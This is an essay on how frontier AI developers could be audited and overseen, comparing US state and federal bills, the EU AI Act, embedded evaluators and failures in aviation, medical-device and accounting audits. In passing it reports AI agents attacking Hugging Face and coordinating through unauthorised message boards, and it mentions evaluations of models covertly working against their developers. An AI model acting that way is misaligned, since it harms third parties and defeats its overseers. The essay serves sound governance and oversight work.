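On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance. The auditor may therefore start work a month before it has a standard to audit against. A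 careful auditor would use that month to work on the scope and the access agreement.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that executives from other companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the September meeting at the White House but did not sign. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A government agency that wrote the standards itself would avoid this problem.

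### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, but the two companies have since acted quite differently.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR can publicly question redactions. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic publicly, finding in May that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

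In an audit like Larkfield's, the ban on customer data would prevent METR from reading conversations to see what a filter had missed. Anthropic might still let METR compare totals, as Calder did, without revealing any customer's words.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the Accord. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of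 models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics pointed out that this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's agreed scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges the narrower scope in a footnote to its announcement.

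Apollo's terms are stricter still about what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under this rule, Calder could have published the gap between the bills and the log, but not the engineer's remark about March.

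| Engagement | Question | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What are the company's risks, incidents and practices? | Deep enough for an audit, if METR checks them against the company's framework |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Is the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report sound? | Review of claims, which could form part of an adequacy assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Are four claims about covert misbehaviour true? | Check of claims, and the nearest to an audit of OpenAI's four |
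| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave in one training run? | Evaluation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Are the company's alignment tests good enough? | Evaluation of one internal control |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training? | Research and technical help |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. But the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four OpenAI engagements tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois auditors will have to test this from 2028.

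### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models and adequate information security, and where necessary they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

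The Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. While qualified evaluators are scarce, many developers could honestly use the second exception, and the AI Office would have to judge whether they had searched hard enough.

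Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, to help monitor it in use. All these requirements concern evaluation. A European evaluator might discover that Larkfield's filter misses 11 requests in 500, but the Code does not require the evaluator to check whether the filter was running in March.

### Annual audits of models that change every month

Suppose Calder finishes its annual report on 1 March and Larkfield replaces the model on 1 June. For the next nine months, the latest audit describes a model that Larkfield no longer sells. A serious incident can be over in days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their main message board on 8 July, and the last significant attack came on 13 July. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A reviewer who read the monitoring records all year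 might have had two months' warning, if the records showed the boards and somebody thought them important.

Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. At Larkfield, Calder would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, because things like the head of safety's powers rarely change from week to week. A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would compare the bills with the filter's log every day and alert Calder to any discrepancy, so the March failure would come to light within 24 hours.

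They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts they are based on change. Calder's certificate would list the model version, the filter settings and the ways customers can access the model. If Larkfield changed one of these significantly, the certificate would show a warning until Calder had reviewed the change.

It is hard to decide which changes are significant, and nobody has yet agreed on a threshold. If Larkfield adjusts its filter every week and each review takes three days, the reviews take 156 working days a year. One solution would be to rerun the secret set of 500 requests automatically after every change, and call Calder in only if the filter misses at least two more requests than the last version Calder examined in person. If each version were compared only with the one before it, Larkfield could make the filter slightly worse many times in a row without triggering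 a review.

Continuous review also keeps auditors close to the people they judge. Chiodo warned Krywko that embedded auditors go to the Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards said the arrangement was likely to cause "cultural capture". Daily software checks avoid most of this because no auditor has to work at Larkfield to run them. For work that must be done on site, Calder could rotate its staff and have a partner who has never worked there sign the annual report.

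The Illinois Act requires only an annual audit, but an auditor there could still list in its report the changes that would make its conclusions outdated.

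## Dividing the powers to review, overrule and penalise

Calder's report changes nothing at Larkfield until someone with legal power acts on it. Suppose Larkfield is now large enough to need a federal adequacy assessment, and Calder is licensed to make one. Calder passes Larkfield's new model after its filter blocks 492 of 500 harmful requests. Government testers then try a technique that an intelligence agency has seen a real group use, and they get past the filter in 90 of 500 attempts. They can't tell Calder how, because nobody at Calder has a security clearance. The national authority thinks Calder was wrong to pass the model, but Larkfield points to the report and keeps selling it.

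The outcome depends on who holds seven powers.

| Power | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act (pending) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the full report | The developer; officials have no explicit right | The Under Secretary; the US Attorney General on request, for adequacy assessments | No compulsory audit report; the AI Office can demand documents |
| Demand correction | Nobody; the auditor can recommend it | The assessor recommends; a court can order compliance with the Act | The Commission |
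| Publish | The developer, with redactions | The developer, with redactions; the Under Secretary reviews disputed ones in assessments | No duty to publish an outside audit |
| Fine | A court, if the state Attorney General sues | A court, if the US or a participating state attorney general sues | The Commission |
| Suspend a model | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The Commission |
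| Hear an appeal | The state courts | The Secretary, then the federal courts in Washington | The EU courts |
| Overrule the auditor | Nobody directly | Nobody directly; the Secretary can suspend a model that passed | The Commission can reach its own conclusion |

### Illinois: officials who may see only the redacted report

Illinois officials might never learn enough to disagree with Calder. Larkfield would receive the full report and have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the Illinois General Assembly allowed redactions in that version too, so they may learn nothing more. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

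Legislators seem to have expected officials to sometimes obtain full reports. The Act exempts "any unredacted version" in the two offices' possession from public-records requests, along with the auditor's working papers. The exemption keeps these documents secret once officials have them but doesn't entitle officials to get them. Larkfield could hand over the report voluntarily, or the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit. Larkfield must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the evidence should still exist. The Act also protects safety staff who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

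Larkfield may redact the report only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns permit, but the Act provides no procedure for challenging them. The Attorney General could seek a penalty by arguing in court that a heavily redacted report is not a "compliant document", but would have to do so without knowing what Larkfield had removed. The legislature could fix this by requiring that the Attorney General automatically receive the full report, which would already be exempt from public-records requests.

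Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's main penalties. The grounds include skipping the audit, failing to report a critical safety incident, making a materially false statement and violating the company's own framework. A clean audit does not bind the court, so the Attorney General could use other evidence to prove that Larkfield broke a promise. But if Larkfield's framework promised only to test the filter, and Larkfield tested it, the government's 90 successful attacks would not prove a violation.

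Even a successful lawsuit would leave the model on sale, because the Act doesn't allow a court to suspend it or order the company to repair a safeguard. The only penalty the emergency management agency can impose itself, after a hearing, is $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement about matters such as the company's owners and contacts. Larkfield could therefore be penalised sooner for omitting a shareholder from that statement than for running a weak filter.

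### The federal bill: from a disputed pass to a repair

The FRONTIER Act would give the government much more information. It also changes several of the post-audit powers in its June predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| Subject | June 2026 draft | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the full assessment and supporting material | The director of CAISI, on request | The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General, on request |
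| Publication of the assessment | No requirement | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Tells the US and participating state attorneys general within seven days, if it stems from a violation | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Emergency suspension | Not in the sponsors' summary | The Commerce Secretary |
| Override of state law | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | New duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

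Calder would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield could not soften a finished report before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could then ask for Calder's test records and see which attacks Calder had left out.

The rules for compliance audits are less clear. One provision lets officials see only a redacted report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary could rely on the second provision, but it does not mention the Attorney General. The texts on state access to adequacy assessments also conflict, because one subsection offers participating attorneys general the assessor's own reports and another sends them the redacted version.

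If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in an assessment was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. This procedure does not cover compliance audits. Extending it to them would be sensible, because missing information in either report can mislead readers.

In the Larkfield case, the Under Secretary's next step would be to order another assessment. Suppose a second licensed assessor has cleared staff, tries the secret technique and recommends a stronger filter. The bill would set this timetable:

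1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, Larkfield tells the assessor what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation.
2. Within another seven days, the assessor gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield sends the Under Secretary the main findings and that opinion.

Larkfield could reply that it intends to do nothing. The assessor would call this inadequate and the Under Secretary would know about it, but the bill does not clearly give anyone the power to order the repair. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations" once, but it only spells out a duty to describe the action taken or planned. A court could order Larkfield to submit a missing response or follow its framework, but it is much less clear that it could order a better filter because an assessor had recommended one.

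The Under Secretary could write a stricter minimum requirement for every developer's framework, but federal rulemaking normally involves publishing a proposal and considering comments, which could take months. The bill would be stronger if the Under Secretary could also order a specific repair by a fixed date, which the developer could quickly appeal in court. Without that power, the authority may have to choose between waiting for a new rule and treating the filter as an emergency.

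### Emergency orders

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act despite a pass from Calder, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists no such power in the June version.

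An order could be narrow. The Secretary might forbid Larkfield to offer advanced virology help to anyone except verified laboratories, instead of taking the whole model off the market. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so that Larkfield could not make a small change and sell the result under another name.

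Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 October, which is day 0:

- Larkfield would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close.
- By day 10, Larkfield may apply for a hearing.
- Within 30 days of the application, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. If Larkfield applied on the last day, this could be day 40.
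- On day 45 at the latest, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. In the slowest case, the Secretary has only five days to do so.
- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but could choose the officer who ran the hearing. Until there was a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a constitutional claim. If the provisional order lapsed without a final one, Larkfield might never get ordinary court review of the weeks it had lost. The government may need to act before a judge can read the evidence, but 45 days is a long time to wait for a judge. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a better rule, which would let the government stop a release for 72 hours before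 going to court.

Larkfield could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The judge would ask whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, rather than make a fresh judgment about the filter. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

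The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is already any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms, so a Secretary could argue that every such risk is "present" as soon as the model exists. On that reading, the emergency power could cover almost any seriously inadequate safeguard. A court might instead give more weight to the word "imminent" and require the danger to be close at hand. Congress should choose between these readings, because a Secretary could otherwise use a vague threat to obtain concessions that the law does not require.

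In the hearing, the Secretary would have to give Larkfield "all information" behind the order, and the bill states no exception for classified material. In this case the best evidence is the secret technique. The government could show it to cleared Larkfield staff or find an unclassified attack that worked as well, but the bill should state what happens if it can do neither.

The bill would also limit informal pressure by making these orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders with redactions. If federal officials already block releases on unstated criteria, as Americans for Responsible Innovation claims, the bill would give developers a way to challenge those decisions.

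### What states could do under a federal law

The July bill keeps the June draft's enforcement role for state attorneys general. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that the same penalty structure in the June draft might be less strict than state law, because Illinois and New York allow $3 million for later violations and do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could be true of several different breaches on one day, but the federal maximum for one long breach would probably be much higher. If Larkfield exempted a customer from a promised filter for 180 days, it could owe up to $180 million under the bill, but only $1 million in Illinois if a court treated the exemption as a single first violation.

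A state attorney general would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. The US Attorney General could join the case or bring a separate one, and a separate federal case would pause the state's claims about the same violations. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on them. This avoids two trials over one filter failure, but a weak federal settlement could end a strong state case. A state lawsuit might still be useful when the federal government does nothing, because the bill does not require federal permission to sue.

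States could not issue emergency orders. If the Commerce Secretary refused to act, a state could sue over a broken promise but could not use the bill to suspend a dangerous model whose developer had kept all its promises.

Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law. The state agency must designate a federal law on its website if that law's incident reporting and audits are at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act and it meets the Act's other conditions. A developer could then declare that it would comply with Illinois law by following the federal one, and breaking the federal rule would also violate the Illinois Act. Larkfield would avoid a second audit but could still face an Illinois penalty. The July bill might prevent this arrangement by overriding the Illinois duties, although its ban on "new" substantive obligations may not cover existing ones.

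### The EU: one authority with most of the powers

Under the EU AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Larkfield might submit Calder's report as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would not need to overrule it, because a private auditor's pass has no legal force for these models.

The AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. An alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, with access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code.

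The experts the Commission appoints must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An auditor that depends on developers' fees would have trouble showing this, so the Commission may find more eligible people in universities and public laboratories than in firms like Calder. It must also be able to match what the best experts can earn elsewhere, or its legal power to appoint them will be of little use.

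If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission could require Larkfield to improve the filter. It could also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Larkfield could instead offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which could then make them binding. If Larkfield refused a required measure, it could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €150 million.

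National authorities mostly police AI systems, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and have a smaller role in supervising models. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about Larkfield's underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

The Commission can investigate, decide and fine, which avoids the gap in the American bill between recommending a fix and ordering one. But this puts all three powers in one institution, and the main outside check is the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission's broad powers also do not guarantee a quick response, because information requests, evaluations and talks could take months.

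### Could a private body do the enforcing?

Congress could try to save time by letting Calder, or a self-regulatory organisation, suspend Larkfield's model directly. US courts would then ask whether the private body was subordinate to a government agency. The agency would need real control over the decision, and a right to be told about it afterwards might not be enough.

The most detailed recent argument about how to divide these powers comes from US horseracing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power over safety and doping rules under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC had too little power over the Authority's rules. Congress then let the FTC change those rules itself.

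That was enough for the Sixth Circuit in 2023 and the Eighth Circuit in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making arrangement in 2024 but objected to enforcement, because the private body could investigate and bring cases without enough FTC control. The courts disagreed about whether the FTC could fix this by writing rules in advance and reviewing penalties later, or had to control enforcement as it happened.

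In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both 2024 horseracing rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had upheld a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund. The company calculated the expected costs and collected the money, but the Federal Communications Commission appointed its board, approved its budget and made the final decisions. *Consumers' Research* therefore gives a fairly safe model, in which the private body does the technical work and the agency makes the decisions.

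*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* is a closer parallel to a suspension. FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast-track procedure that could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the disciplinary hearing continue and did not declare FINRA as a whole unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

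A private AI body could therefore test Larkfield's filter, find a violation and propose a penalty with much less legal risk than if it shut down the model. To be safe, Congress should give the national authority power to change the body's rules, direct or stop its investigations, and review any severe penalty before it takes effect. FERC's power to review regional penalties is a useful precedent for that review. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would be more open to legal challenge if they wrote their own requirements and collected fines without such controls.

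The FRONTIER Act seems fairly safe on this point because its assessors only test, recommend and refer, while the Secretary suspends models and courts impose fines. Leaving fines to the courts also reduces another risk. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024 that a defendant is entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, and an AI agency that imposed large fines itself might face the same objection.

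EU law puts more weight on how much discretion a body has. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about a levy on scrap metal, the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, because the law set precise conditions and limits.

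In June 2024, the Court applied similar reasoning to the EU agency that winds up failing banks. The agency had drawn up a plan for Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and the Commission had endorsed it. The Court held that a legal challenge had to target the Commission's decision, because the Commission had taken responsibility for the plan's discretionary parts.

For AI, this means that outside experts can measure how often Larkfield's filter fails, but the Commission should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and answer for that decision in court. The American cases start from a different question but suggest much the same division. Under both approaches, it is risky to let a private assessor weigh a model's benefits and dangers and decide whether the public may use it.

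### What a passed audit is worth in a lawsuit

Suppose the government does not act in time, and a group uses Larkfield's model to make a pathogen that kills 80 people. If the victims' families sue, Larkfield will show the court that it passed Calder's audit.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have made such a certificate a legal shield against some claims for injury and property damage. The shield would have given developers a reason to buy a voluntary audit, and predictable liability might have encouraged them to invest in better safeguards. But the shield would have been most valuable when the auditor was wrong. The families, who had no say in choosing Calder, would have lost much of their claim because Calder missed an attack.

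The enacted rule is more modest. According to the text in GovBuddy, the fact that someone performed an audit under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A jury could treat Calder's audit as a sign that Larkfield had been careful, but it could also hear that Calder never tried the attack that succeeded, or that Larkfield had ignored a warning. Failing to follow one of the state's standards does not by itself create liability.

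This is a better rule because a strong audit should help a developer more than a weak one. But a company that commissions a voluntary audit and receives a bad report may have produced evidence against itself, so some developers will prefer not to commission one. A compulsory audit removes that choice, although the developer can still influence what goes into the report.

The Illinois Act does not let private citizens sue over violations, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The families might still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the published audit as evidence. The FRONTIER Act would not shield developers from liability either, though it would protect their licensed assessors.

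### Immunity for auditors

If the FRONTIER Act were law, the families would probably recover nothing from Calder, because the Act gives licensed assessors immunity. The exception for wilful misconduct covers only death and serious injury, so a company that lost $2 billion in property would have no claim against the assessor.

The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The families would have to show that Calder acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that made harm highly probable. Skipping tests to save money might not meet that definition. The bill also rules out wilful misconduct if the assessor met its legal duties and followed the government's rules, guidelines and recommendations. The July bill drops the June draft's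 requirement that families set out each part of their claim in detail at the start.

Some protection is reasonable because a small firm could not insure itself against an epidemic, and because courts judge with hindsight, when an attack that nobody had imagined can look obvious. The families could still sue Larkfield, which built the model, profited from it and has far more money.

But the proposed immunity is too broad. It covers serious carelessness as well as honest mistakes, and it removes one of the few penalties that do not depend on the government noticing a bad assessment. It also applies only to catastrophic risks, so Calder might, oddly, be open to an ordinary negligence claim if its mistake contributed to 20 deaths but immune if it contributed to 80. It is also unclear whether specialist subcontractors are immune. They "stand in the place" of the licensed assessor for its obligations,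 but the immunity clause mentions only the assessor.

A cap on liability would keep small firms in the market without excusing careless work. Congress could make an assessor liable for gross negligence up to five times its annual fee from the developer, and require it to insure that amount. If Calder's fee were $5 million, its maximum liability would be $25 million. This would pay only a small part of the cost of an epidemic, but it would give Calder's insurer a reason to ask which attacks Calder had left out of its tests before passing the model.

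## Supervising the auditors and detecting failure

The national authority can withdraw Calder's licence only if it learns that Calder's report was wrong. Larkfield has no reason to point out a mistake in its favour, Calder has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the public sees only a redacted version. The authority therefore needs its own ways of finding bad audits, preferably before one contributes to an epidemic.

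### What each tool can find

Calder could wrongly pass Larkfield's filter by skipping the tests, running poor ones, believing false records, or finding a fault and leaving it out of the report. No single tool detects all of these failures.

| Tool | How it works | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of audit files | The authority reads the auditor's notes, test records and drafts | Skipped work and conclusions without evidence | Records that the developer forged or withheld |
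| Re-audit | A second auditor repeats the work | Wrong results, whether careless or dishonest | Mistakes that both auditors make because they use the same method |
| Unannounced visit | Inspectors arrive, or demand live data, without notice | Evidence that the developer stages for auditors | Faults that ended before the visit |
| Incident data | The authority compares real failures with earlier audit reports | Faults that audits overlooked | Faults that have not yet caused an incident |
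| Whistleblowers | Staff of the developer or auditor report what they know | Concealment and pressure on auditors | Problems that insiders have not noticed or are afraid to report |
| Comparison between auditors | The authority compares auditors' findings on similar work | An auditor that is consistently lenient | Leniency that all the auditors share |

The pending FRONTIER Act would provide some of these tools. A licensed assessor would have to keep its supporting material for at least five years, so an inspector could check whether Calder sent the 500 requests. The bill has no similar rule for compliance auditors' working papers.

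The incident reports required by the U.S. House of Representatives bill would leave out near misses, which are the most useful evidence about an auditor because nobody has yet been hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill limits that term to tampering with or theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. If Larkfield's filter failed for six hours and nobody exploited the gap, Larkfield would not have to report it.

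Employees, like any member of the public, could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the bill does not protect them from dismissal, and the Under Secretary would not have to review reports from anyone except developers. Illinois protects safety staff who go to its Attorney General. A complete scheme would extend that protection to the auditor's employees, who may be the only people who know that a partner deleted a finding.

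### Boeing's certifiers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets a unit inside Boeing certify aircraft on its behalf. Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, but they legally represent the FAA. The main reason for the arrangement is expertise. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026).

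Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

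In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about the session and not reported it. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure. If the FAA had run such a survey itself, it could have had this warning two years before the first crash.

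The Boeing 737 Max crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit and prohibits managers from interfering with the unit's work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The Act also protects employees who report violations.

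The FAA had already taken back one job from Boeing's unit, which kept its other functions. From November 2019, FAA inspectors issued each new 737 MAX its airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the finished aircraft is safe to operate. In February 2022, they began issuing the certificates for new 787s as well, because of production defects.

In August 2023, FAA officials tried to give the job back. View from the Wing reports that, according to the inspector general, the officials had no objective criteria for the decision, inspectors were finding more problems with the 737, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The plan stalled in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

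The next attempt was better designed because Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025, which gave the agency two similar groups of aircraft to compare. When the trial began, FAA (2025) said that inspectors would also observe whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. FAA (2026) describes the quality findings over eight months as "comparable". On 20 July 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA continues to inspect and audit production.

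Having a regulator and its delegate take turns is a good way to test the delegate, but this trial provides limited evidence. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the FAA's announcement gives neither the numbers nor how large a difference would have counted as a failure. More importantly, both groups checked whether each aircraft matched its approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so neither would have rejected an aircraft for having it.

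An AI authority could copy the method by having Calder and a government team take turns checking Larkfield's weekly filter updates. After a year, each would have checked about 26. Comparing their results might show that Calder was careless, but not that the standard itself allowed a dangerous filter.

### PIP's implants and the inspector who gave notice

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, was the notified body whose approval PIP needed to sell implants in the EU. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP eight times, with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder told police that his staff hid the evidence before the visits.

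American inspectors had found serious quality problems at PIP's factory in 2000, and French surgeons later reported an unusual number of ruptures. The invoices were another clue, because a company that buys too little approved gel for the implants it sells must be filling them with something else. Calder made the same kind of comparison between Larkfield's bills and the filter log. In March 2010 French inspectors found the unapproved gel and the regulator stopped sales.

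About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women in France to consider having theirs removed. Two years later, a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court accepted that the law existed to protect patients, and left it to national courts to decide when a negligent notified body had to compensate them. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June, but in 2021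 French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable in other patients' cases.

The rules the Court was interpreting had a serious weakness. An auditor had to look harder only after finding something suspicious, but one that never opened the invoices was unlikely to find anything. A new EU regulation corrected this. It was adopted two months after the ruling and has applied to manufacturers since 2021. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without notice at least once every five years and test samples. National authorities must also inspect the notified bodies and review some of their files.

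The stricter system reduced the number of notified bodies. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices, partly because the remaining bodies couldn't process all the applications in time. An AI authority with three qualified auditors would have even less spare capacity.

Surprise checks would be cheaper for AI than for implants, because nobody has to travel. The authority could open an ordinary customer account and send harmful requests, or demand that morning's filter log within an hour. It would have to do this far more often than once every five years, since Larkfield may replace its model within months.

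### Enron's auditor and the board that inspects auditors

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other services.

Andersen's own specialists were worried about Enron's accounting. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of it, but the partners responsible for the client overruled him and took him off the account after Enron complained. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. That August an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the company's chairman about its accounting. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

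The large accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing, which left companies that needed a large international auditor with four to choose from.

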